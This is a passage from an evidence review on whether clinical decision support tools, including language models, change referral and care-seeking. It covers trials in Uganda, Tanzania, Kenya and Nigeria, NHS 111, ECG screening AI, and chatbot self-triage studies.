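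The reason for that increase is unclear. Beynon and colleagues suggest that staff who recognised severe illness may have given a single dose of medicine before referral, which leaves a child only partly treated if the family never goes to hospital. Staff may also have felt reassured by a normal oxygen reading in a child with other danger signs. The paper cites a study in Malawi that is consistent with this second explanation. Staff there referred 84% of children with severe pneumonia who had both low oxygen and other severe signs, but 42% of those with the signs alone. The increase may also reflect missing records. If a nurse recommended hospital, the family refused and the nurse wrote nothing down, a later admission would count as a complication, so clinics that recommend hospital more often would look worse on this measure.

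In Kenya and Senegal, Langet and colleagues compared 17,761 children seen before the tools arrived with 32,819 seen afterwards. The urgent referral rate stayed at 0.4% for older children and 0.6% for infants, and severe complications did not change significantly. Antibiotic prescriptions fell by about 22 percentage points among older children. The referral result is weak evidence that the tools had no effect, because the researchers had planned for a starting rate of 3% and a long strike by health workers in Senegal began two weeks after the tools arrived. In Kenya, where more staff used the tools, referral of older children rose from 0.3% to 0.6% when the analysis included only consultations that used them as intended.

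Swiss TPH, which coordinated TIMCI, lists transport, cost, doubts about the quality of hospital care and the balance of power within families as reasons why children did not reach hospital. These had little to do with the devices. Removing one barrier may not be enough. Beynon and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh where 81% of caregivers of children with severe pneumonia declined referral even though the researchers offered help with the journey.

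### When the tool offers an alternative

Unlike the malaria test, the tool in Tanzania's DYNAMIC trial suggested what to do instead when it advised against a treatment. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 health facilities to usual care or to ePOCT+, a tablet-based algorithm. ePOCT+ came with an oximeter, a test for anaemia and a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps show whether a child needs antibiotics. The algorithm proposed diagnoses and treatments, and clinicians could overrule it.

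Clinicians using ePOCT+ prescribed antibiotics to 23.2% of children, compared with 70.1% for clinicians without it. Nearly half of all children therefore no longer received the usual drug, much as with the malaria test in Uganda. Yet clinicians referred only 1.2% of children to hospital with the tool, compared with 1.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients and facilities, the tool roughly doubled the chance of referral (relative risk 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 3.74). The raw difference was much smaller and could have been chance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even a doubling would be far smaller than the increase in Uganda.

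The two trials differ in other ways. ePOCT+ went mostly to clinical officers with two or three years of training, who could manage many more illnesses than a village volunteer. The main figure also covered only referrals for hospital admission. Still, the comparison suggests that doubt about the usual treatment raises referral mainly when the frontline worker has nothing else to offer.

Patients did about as well with ePOCT+ as without it. By day seven, 3.7% had failed to improve or had needed an unplanned admission, compared with 3.8% under usual care. There were 9 deaths with the tool and 11 without. The extra referrals do not seem to have put more children in hospital, since Tan and colleagues could confirm admission for 25 children referred with the tool and 29 referred without it. An earlier version of the algorithm had better results in *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker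 point-of-care tests*, a trial with 3,739 feverish children in Dar es Salaam. It classed more children as severely ill than another electronic algorithm did, and 43% fewer failed to recover by day seven. That trial also changed which children received antibiotics, so better detection of severe illness may not explain the difference in recovery.

A sister study in Rwanda shows how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, compared 16 health centres that used ePOCT+ with 16 that did not yet have it. Clinicians referred 6.55% of children in the first group and 2.79% in the second. When the second group received the tool five months later, its rate fell slightly, to 2.55%, so the first group had probably been seeing sicker children or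 referring more readily all along.

Results for other algorithms vary just as widely. Langet and colleagues list studies that found no effect on referral in Burkina Faso and South Africa, and an increase from 3.0% to 9.5% in Nigeria. In one Tanzanian comparison they list, the referral rate was 0.4% with paper guidelines and 6.6% with an expanded algorithm. The tools called "decision support" evidently differ too much to have one effect on referral.

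### Telephone triage in England

NHS 111 is England's telephone line for health problems that are urgent but not life-threatening. Most call handlers have no clinical training. They work through questions in a program called NHS Pathways, which directs the caller to a service or to self-care, and they can send an ambulance themselves. In the first year at four pilot sites, they triaged about 277,000 calls with the program. *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (BMJ, 2013) reports that 28% of those calls went on to a nurse for advice.

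The main evaluation, *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), compared four pilot sites with three control sites over 36 months, in areas with a total population of 3.6 million. According to Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers*, emergency activity rose by 2.9% at the pilot sites relative to the control sites, and the service sent more ambulances. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* summarises the early findings as more ambulance activity but no significant effect on emergency department use.

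Cautious software may be part of the explanation, but the study evaluated a whole new service, including a new phone number that anyone could ring at any hour. Some callers would otherwise have waited until morning, so any ambulance sent to them was an additional one. Others would have gone straight to an emergency department, but the service advised them to see a family doctor instead. The total depends on how many callers of each kind there were and how readily the program recommends an ambulance.

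Later research has not settled the matter. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* describes some studies that suggest the service adds to demand and others that suggest it prevents many unnecessary visits to emergency departments, and notes that callers often ignore the advice. Counts of ambulances and visits can't measure over-escalation. Small errors would matter a great deal because the line receives 20.6 million calls a year, though nearly 18% of callers hang up before they reach an adviser (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026, *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*). If advisers sent an ambulance to one more in every hundred callers they spoke to, they would send about 170,000 more ambulances a year.

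Since 2017, patients have also been able to answer a version of the same questions online, without a call handler. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* finds little definitive evidence that this kind of online and telephone triage manages demand effectively.

### How far these results apply to AI

The Ugandan trials are a poor guide to what happens when a language model casts doubt on a diagnosis. If a health worker tells a chatbot about a feverish child who tested negative for malaria, it will usually list several other possible causes and something to do about each. That makes the chatbot more like ePOCT+ than like a malaria test. Suppose a chatbot had supplied a diagnosis and a home treatment for half of the children who tested negative where malaria was common, and workers had then referred those children as rarely as the ones with malaria. The referral rate in the test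 villages would have been about 19% instead of 35%. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many of the diagnoses were right.

A malaria test is also much easier to check than a language model's advice. The test gives one result, a supervisor can repeat it on the same child, and researchers can measure its error rates in advance. A language model's advice depends on what the user types, may cover five diagnoses at once, and can change if the user asks again. It can also be hard to tell whether a worker followed the advice, because one response may recommend both home treatment and a visit to a doctor "if symptoms worsen". Fixed algorithms such as ePOCT+ and NHS Pathways fall in between, because they cover many conditions but always give the same recommendation for the same answers.

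The Ugandan children with a high fever and a positive malaria test are probably the closest parallel to one danger of AI, that a diagnosis can make a case seem finished when the child may still need referral. The health workers had a correct diagnosis and an effective drug, and they referred fewer than one in ten of these children. A malaria test can make a case seem finished only when it is positive. A language model could do so far more often, because it can produce a plausible explanation for almost any set of symptoms. Unlike a test strip, though, it can also prompt the worker to check whether the child has had convulsions or is refusing to drink before sending the family home.

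## Do clinicians with AI support refer more patients or fewer?

Trials of AI in clinics and hospitals have mostly found little change in the total number of patients clinicians refer for specialist tests. In the most informative trials, the AI changed which patients were referred. There is hardly any evidence yet for language models, because the main field studies did not compare overall referral rates with and without the AI.

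Most of the trials tested classifiers, which estimate whether a patient has one condition and may send an alert if the risk is high. The alert usually points to a single next step, so its effect on referral is fairly easy to measure. A language model can read all of a clinician's notes and comment on the whole plan, and referral is only one of many things it might bring up.

### Heart tracings and heart scans

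The clearest results come from AI that looks for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity that many patients have anyway. Doctors measure the heart's strength by its ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction is common and treatable, but Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* that it often goes undiagnosed, especially early on, when symptoms are vague. Confirming it requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

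The American EAGLE trial tested this with 358 primary care clinicians and more than 22,000 patients. Half of the clinicians received the AI's reading of their patients' ECGs, and the other half worked as usual. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and more emails followed if the clinician neither ordered one nor explained why not. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) report in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* that 2.1% of patients in the AI group received a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% in the other group.

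The total number of echocardiograms did not differ significantly between the groups, but *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians with the AI ordered more of them for high-risk patients. Since the emails could only encourage scans, one might expect the total to rise too. There may have been too few high-risk patients for their extra scans to show up in the total. Clinicians could also look up negative results in the patient's record, which may have led them to scan fewer of the other patients. In either case, the total doesn't reveal the change in ordering, as with the mixed clinic in the earlier worked example.

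*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a similar result from a trial in a Taiwanese hospital, which randomly assigned 13,631 inpatients of non-cardiologists to AI-read ECGs or standard care. Nearly the same share of each group had an echocardiogram (17.1% with AI and 17.3% without), but 1.5% of the AI group and 1.1% of the control group were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction within 30 days. If all the new diagnoses came from those echocardiograms, doctors found about nine cases per hundred patients scanned in the AI group and about six in the control group.

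In Taiwan, the doctors also asked experts for help more often. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a 2026 review, reports that the alerts mainly increased cardiology consultations for high-risk patients and credits these consultations with making the scans more productive.

It's harder to say how many of the extra escalations were unnecessary. Among high-risk patients in the Taiwanese trial, 13.0% of the AI group had a new diagnosis within 30 days, compared with 8.9% of the control group. Some of the alerts for the other 87% of the AI group were probably false alarms, but some of those patients may never have had a scan. Neither trial was designed to show that earlier diagnosis kept patients alive or out of hospital.

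### A dementia marker with no effect on its own

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* reports that more than half of older adults with dementia in American primary care never receive a formal and timely diagnosis. The trial tested a "passive digital marker", an algorithm that searches existing health records for signs of dementia, with 5,325 patients at clinics for underserved communities.

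Jain and colleagues report that clinicians at clinics using the marker alone assessed 27.8% of patients for dementia, compared with 29% under usual care, and diagnosed 10.3%, compared with 12.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for assessments runs from 28% lower odds to 22% higher, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. At clinics that combined the marker with a patient questionnaire, 15.4% of patients received a new diagnosis. No clinics used the questionnaire alone, so the questionnaire may account for the entire increase over usual care.

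Jain and colleagues think studies in this field differ too much to explain why some tools work and others don't, but the model of Amin and colleagues suggests one possible reason. A marker built from the clinic's own records mostly overlaps with what the clinician already knows, so it may add little. A questionnaire adds new information, and so does an AI that finds an ECG pattern the clinician would have missed. The ECG alerts also named one specific test and kept reminding clinicians about it.

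### Software that clinicians rarely open

A tool can't affect referral much if clinicians don't use it. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of software for back, joint and muscle pain that used fixed pathways rather than AI. Researchers randomly assigned 19 general practices to have the software or not, and counted referrals for 10,182 patients. The main problem was that clinicians in the practices with the software used it for only 8.6% of eligible patients.

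The trial found no significant difference in any kind of referral between the two groups of practices. But when clinicians used the software, they made urgent specialist referrals for 6.9% of patients and referred 20.6% to community services such as physiotherapy, compared with 3.6% for each in the control practices. Hill and colleagues take the urgent referrals as a sign that the software helped clinicians recognise dangerous symptoms.

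Another explanation is that clinicians may have opened the software mainly when they had already decided to refer someone, because it also automates the referral. In the same practices, they made urgent referrals for only about 1.6% of the patients for whom they did not use it. We would expect a gap that large if clinicians were choosing which patients to use it for. Randomisation doesn't rule this out, because it determined which practices had the software, not which patients it was used for.

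Even if the software caused the whole difference, raising urgent referrals from 3.6% to 6.9% among 8.6% of patients would add less than 0.3 percentage points to a practice's overall rate. So a health service can use a null result from a trial with low uptake to predict what will happen if it simply installs the software, but can learn little from it about what happens when clinicians use it.

### Skin and eye tools

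AI that reads images of skin or eyes seems well suited to referral decisions, since a family doctor often has to decide from appearance whether a patient needs a specialist. But the field studies mostly measured accuracy and did not count referrals.

Jain and colleagues describe a Swedish study of a melanoma app in 36 primary care centres. The app had an area under the curve of 0.960, meaning it would rank a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 96% of the time. But every lesion had the standard work-up whatever the app's result, so the app could not change anyone's care. Clinicians also chose which lesions to include, and the app might do worse on the wider range of spots and moles that patients ask about. Whether the app raised or lowered referrals would depend on how many of those lesions doctors already investigate.

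A rough calculation from the results for an Australian glaucoma tool suggests that a practice's rule for failed photographs could affect specialists' workload far more than the AI's accuracy does. The tool detected 65% of cases and correctly cleared 94.6% of people without the disease, but only 277 of the 414 participants had usable images. If a practice screened 1,000 patients, 3% of whom had glaucoma, it would get usable images for about 669 at the same rate. Among those patients, the tool would flag about 48, roughly 13 of whom would have the disease, and miss seven cases. The other 331 patients would have no result. If the doctor referred all of them to be safe, failed photographs would cause nearly seven times as many referrals as the AI's flags.

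Two studies of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, came closer to measuring what clinicians and patients did. In one, three of four general practitioners changed their screening criteria after they began using an AI system. In the other, an American clinic photographed patients' eyes during ordinary diabetes visits, and software classified the images and recommended whether to refer. Naye and colleagues report that these 180 patients attended eye appointments more often than 974 earlier patients at the same clinic. Few AI studies measure completed escalations like these. However, the AI group was small, and Naye and colleagues rate all the non-randomised studies in their review as having a serious or critical risk of bias.

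### Alerts about patients who are getting worse

In hospitals, AI alerts can also warn staff that a patient is deteriorating. The CONCERN system predicts this partly from nurses' records, because nurses tend to check on a patient and write notes more often when they are worried. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a trial of the system, which aims to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests and several other bad outcomes, including unanticipated transfers to intensive care.

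A transfer to intensive care is an escalation, so counting it as a bad outcome can be misleading. Transfers could fall because earlier treatment on the ward made intensive care unnecessary, or because staff wrongly kept patients on the ward. The number of deaths helps to distinguish these explanations. It would be worrying if deaths rose as transfers fell. More transfers and fewer deaths would suggest that more of the right patients were reaching intensive care.

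### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The largest trial of a language model in primary care took place at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians at such clinics are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the clinician's notes during the visit and automatically showed a green, yellow or red signal with comments.

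The trial compared referrals only for young children with possible malnutrition. Clinicians with the AI referred 44 of 130 eligible children to a nutritionist (34%), and those without it referred 35 of 120 (29%). After adjustment, the odds of referral were 14% higher with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 39% lower to more than twice as high, so the AI could have greatly increased or reduced these referrals.

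The main outcome, "treatment failure" within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI but was not statistically significant. Treatment failure included delayed or missed referrals, but also inappropriate prescriptions, missed diagnoses, unplanned visits to a hospital or emergency department, and returning to the clinic with the same symptoms. An AI that prevented missed referrals but caused more prescribing errors could therefore leave the total unchanged. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral when they arrived. Clinicians would probably have recognised most of these emergencies without AI, but excluding them made needed referrals rarer in the trial than in the clinics' normal work.

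The trial provides more evidence on how clinicians responded to advice. An expert panel of six family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel judged the clinician's choice not clinically justified in 716 cases (71.6%).

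Most of the 716 choices that the panel considered unjustified involved a clinician rejecting good advice or following only part of it. Only 82 alerts had a neutral or unfavourable rating, so at least 634 of the unjustified choices involved good advice. Clinicians fully followed no more than 195 of those alerts, which leaves at least 439 cases where they relied on the AI too little. Overreliance must have been much less common. If clinicians treat advice to refer in the same way, some patients who need an expert will stay at the clinic even when the AI is right. The red alerts could concern any part of a patient's care, though, so the 71.6% isn't an error rate for referrals.

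These clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which may have left less for the AI to improve. Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer models to do better, and treat their results as a measurement of one model at one time. Much stronger models have come out since, but it isn't clear that a better model would stop clinicians from setting aside good advice.

### A language model in Nigerian clinics

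In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which was which. Because the workers' plans were not used to treat patients, the researchers could study bad advice without putting patients at risk.

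The workers said that, outside the study, they would refer 77% of the patients to a physician. The researchers do not compare this figure before and after the AI's comments, so the study did not measure the AI's effect on referral. Physicians rated 33% of the patients as seriously ill, so at least 44% of all patients would have been referred despite not being seriously ill. Those referrals may still have been reasonable, because many of the patients were adults with problems outside the workers' usual role, and a patient can need a physician without being seriously ill.

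With a default this high, an AI assistant can lower referral far more than it can raise it. The model's instructions also favored lower referral. They called for advice that would let the worker treat the patient that day, and listed the tests and treatments available at the clinic. They also told the model to point out signs of serious illness, but did not mention referral. A health service that wanted such a tool to improve referrals would have to include that in the instructions.

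The study's closest measure of referral came from asking physicians whether plans were missing "care instructions", a category that included referrals and advice on home care. They found instructions missing from 41.1% of the original plans, and the rate was 2.2 percentage points lower for the revised plans. That small improvement could have come entirely from the advice on home care.

The study did measure laboratory tests, which also require choosing the right patients. The researchers offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could also find cases the workers had missed.

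| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Workers' testing rate before AI comments | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Workers' testing rate after AI comments | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Physicians' testing rate | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Change in number of tests ordered | −30 | +15 | +27 |
| Change in number of cases found | −1 | +1 | +1 |

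The same model led workers to test less for malaria, where they had been testing far too much, and more for anaemia, where they had missed most cases. Both changes look sensible from the rates alone, but there's no sign that the AI helped workers pick the right patients. Only one of the 27 extra anaemia tests found a case, when testing 27 eligible patients at random would have found about three, though the numbers are small and bad luck could explain the difference. The lost malaria case was the worker's mistake. The model's advice was to confirm malaria with a test before treating, and the worker removed the test from the plan but left the drug in.

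Workers were not good at telling useful advice from harmful advice. The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, and workers followed 34% of them. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each recommendation would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. Workers followed about 37% of those that would move it closer and 34% of those that would move it further away, so having a human make the final decision provided very little protection against bad advice.

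Of the 19 workers who answered the final survey, 18 felt more confident in their decisions with the AI. The workers reported that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and made an error in only 0.5%. Yet physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments reduced that by less than one percentage point. A worker who feels more confident without becoming more accurate may keep patients who should see a physician. We can't know from this study whether this would happen, because the workers stated their referral plans only once for each patient.

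### Comparing AI advice with doctors' decisions

Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) compared an AI's recommendations with physicians' final recommendations in 461 virtual urgent care visits. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026), summarises the results. The study's reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits, compared with 67.1% for the physicians'. The AI was more likely to pick up red flags (signs of a possible emergency) and to suggest necessary tests and referrals. Physicians were better at taking in new information during the visit and at avoiding needless emergency referrals.

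This suggests that the AI had a lower threshold for escalation than the physicians. It would identify more of the patients who needed more care, but it would also send more patients to an emergency department unnecessarily. A health service might accept that if its emergency departments had room. But the study compared recommendations and did not count referrals, so we don't know how many patients would have been in each group.

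The comparison is probably biased in the AI's favor. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the researchers left out cases in which the AI had low confidence, which are likely to include many where a physician's judgement matters most. It's also unclear whether the physicians had seen the AI's recommendations before making their own.

The Nigerian study gives another reason for caution. Abaluck and colleagues asked senior academic doctors to judge the care plans of 59 patients from the written records. The share of plans in which these doctors found errors was about 16 percentage points lower with AI assistance. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a difference of only about four points, which could have been chance. The academic doctors may have known more about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure, or the examining physicians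 may have known things about the patients that weren't in the notes. A reviewer who only reads the record of an urgent care visit also lacks any information that wasn't written down.

Ba Srada and colleagues found no study in which AI reduced unnecessary referrals. They write in the abstract that AI "did not reduce unnecessary referrals", but their results table more accurately lists the effect as "not established". None of the included studies compared actual referrals against an independent standard of whether the patient needed one. The nearest evidence was an experiment on sore throats in which clinicians with AI asked for more confirmatory tests.

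The review itself is weak. It included six studies from a search that found only 31 records, while Jain and colleagues and Naye and colleagues each started with more than 3,500 records. One person chose the studies, extracted the data and judged the risk of bias. All the authors work for a health company in Saudi Arabia, and they registered the review only after completing it. The text also garbles some of the urgent care figures that are clear in the tables. The review's conclusion that the evidence on referral has "very low" certainty is still reasonable, and would probably have been the same with a better search.

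One of the six studies compared an AI system with the experts clinicians escalate to, using 50 questions that clinicians in Africa had sent to volunteer physicians. The AI mentioned red flags in 52% of its answers, compared with 8% for the physicians, and suggested next diagnostic steps in 100%, compared with 84%. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. If clinicians asked the AI first, fewer questions would reach the volunteers, but the additional red flags and suggested tests might lead to more referrals to local hospitals.

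### Why there is so little direct evidence

Few of these trials were designed to study referral. The main outcome in the ECG and dementia trials was new diagnoses. Hill and colleagues measured quality of care as their main outcome and referrals as a secondary one. The Kenyan trial counted missed referrals as part of treatment failure, and the Nigerian study focused on errors and harm. The TIMCI trial of oximeters tested much simpler tools, but one of its two main outcomes was hospital admission after a referral.

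The systematic reviews found the same gap. Of the 11 AI systems that Naye and colleagues examined, only the ECG tool and one of the retinal tools had a referral function. No study in that review reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so when a tool failed, we can't tell whether its advice was poor or clinicians ignored good advice. Jain and colleagues found ten AI studies and classified only the Australian glaucoma study as referral support. That study measured accuracy. Neither review included a trial of a language model.

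The reviews also disagree about how far to trust the few good trials. In reviews published within two weeks of each other, Naye and colleagues rated EAGLE's risk of bias as high, while Jain and colleagues had only "some concerns".

Researchers may avoid using referral as a main outcome partly because a higher referral rate, unlike a higher rate of correct diagnoses, is not clearly good or bad, and because following up patients who weren't referred is expensive.

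The Kenyan researchers have already done most of that work. They phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, whether or not the clinician had referred them. Doctors who did not know which group each patient was in then reviewed the reported problems. The trial was large enough to detect a change from 2% to 1% in its main outcome, so it could probably have detected a doubling of referrals from 1% to 2%. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised clinical outcomes, along with the clinicians' notes and the AI's advice, within a year of publication. If the release separates missed referrals from other failures, other researchers could check whether the AI prevented any missed referrals.

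## Do members of the public seek professional help more or less after asking an AI?

People who ask an AI about a symptom at home have to decide for themselves between self-care, an appointment and an emergency department. In experiments, general chatbots have slightly raised the urgency of the care people choose or left it about the same, while older symptom-checking apps have more often lowered it. In surveys, many people report skipping a doctor after asking AI, and many report seeing one because of it. Very few studies have counted actual visits.

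### Symptom checkers

A symptom checker is an app or website that asks about a person's age, sex and symptoms, then lists possible causes and recommends a level of care. The best-known ones predate large language models. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that symptom checkers recommended the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. Language models ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople deciding for themselves from 47.3% to 62.4%.

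Symptom checkers seldom recommend staying at home. In a Portuguese study by Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), *From Advice to Action*, the symptom checker Ada recommended self-care or a pharmacist to only 12% of 1,470 users. But cautious advice can still reduce escalation if the user was planning to seek more urgent care than the checker recommends.

*Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) studied 158,083 sessions with Buoy, an American symptom checker. Among users who had a definite plan both before and after the session, 32% switched to less urgent care and 4% to more urgent care. Part of this shift may be an artefact, because Buoy offered "self-treatment" and "watch and wait" as answers only at the end of the session, so users who already meant to stay at home couldn't say so at the start. The researchers had no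 data on what users did afterwards.

### Deciding with a chatbot's help

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Ada, a symptom checker, with ChatGPT. Six hundred people in Germany each read a description of symptoms that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, saw advice from one of the two tools, and then chose again.

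| | Ada | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to more urgent care | 11% | 13% |
| Switched to less urgent care | 16% | 4% |
| Correct decisions, before and after | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |
| Emergencies recognised | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| Self-care cases recognised | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |

Both tools seemed to help people recognise emergencies, but the trial included too few emergencies to be sure. The clearest difference was in cases that needed only self-care. People were already bad at recognising these, and ChatGPT's advice made them worse at it. After reading the advice, they sent more than nine in ten of these cases to a professional.

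Interviews with another 24 people suggest one reason. Those who found the advice confusing tended to choose more urgent care. One person had been fairly sure a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first.

The people in the trial saw a ready-made answer, whereas in a real conversation the user decides what to tell the chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested real conversations in a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best answer to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally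 would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average when given the full scenario without a human user. Participants who used the models did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the controls. They were also worse than the controls at naming a relevant medical condition.

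Participants often gave the models too little information and often failed to use what the models told them. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but in only 66–73% of conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

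The models had little effect on the urgency of the care people chose. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user would have picked a more urgent option than a randomly chosen control participant about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), where 50% means no difference. The figures for the other two models were 53% and 51%, and Bean and colleagues treated none of these differences as statistically significant.

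Whether a push towards more care helps depends on how much care people would seek without it. In the British study, participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended, so a push might have helped. In the German trial, most people wanted to see a doctor about problems they could have treated themselves, and ChatGPT made this worse.

Both experiments used models from 2024. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI says that its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions and to direct users to a professional when needed. Follow-up questions might recover some of the information that users leave out, and directing more users to professionals might increase escalation.

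### What chatbots recommend

The ChatGPT Health evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues found frequent errors in both directions. The tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies. When a patient needed only to rest at home, it recommended more care in 64.8% of answers, usually a routine appointment and never a visit to an emergency department.

This over-triage was much more common when the case description left out findings such as test results and vital signs (95.3%, compared with 34.4% when they were included). For a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home in all 16 answers when the patient had a negative test for strep (a bacterial infection). Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 answers. Few people at home have a strep test result, so the higher rate is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

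The evidence for the 52% figure is weaker. It comes from four case descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), with 16 variants of each description. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no such errors in 128 answers.

It responded to suicidal thoughts more erratically. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, all 16 answers included a banner linking to a crisis line when the description gave only symptoms, but none did when the description also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

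OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower called the study of ChatGPT Health "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The researchers had told it to pick one of four levels of care without asking any. The researchers expect it to do worse in real use, because patients leave out symptoms that the clinicians' descriptions included.

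In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same cases to six models and changed how the models received and answered them. They did not test ChatGPT Health.

| Format | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by choosing a letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer in free text | 50% |
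| The same message, answer by choosing a letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as an error recommended same-day care. When the ketoacidosis case came without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to an emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe.

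This advice is sensible for a patient who follows all of it, but the patient must find a meter, use it correctly and understand the result before deciding whether to escalate. Given how much the British participants lost between the model's advice and their final answers, I expect some patients would miss the condition and remember only that they should see a doctor that day.

Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Each model recommended care that was more urgent than necessary in 5% to 8% of all cases. The questions differed from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so we can't credit the lower rates to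 better models alone.

Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot the remaining errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots underestimated a psychiatric emergency in 23 answers and rated their confidence as high in all of them.

### What people say they did

*Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?*, from TechTarget, cites an OpenAI estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask it a health question each week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them then saw a doctor, so most of the evidence on that comes from surveys.

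In an early 2026 poll by the American health research organisation KFF, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. For mental health, the figure was 58%. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese, 2026) reports that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI. West Health (2026), which ran that survey with Gallup, estimates that over 66 million adults have used AI for health advice, so about one user in five skipped a visit.

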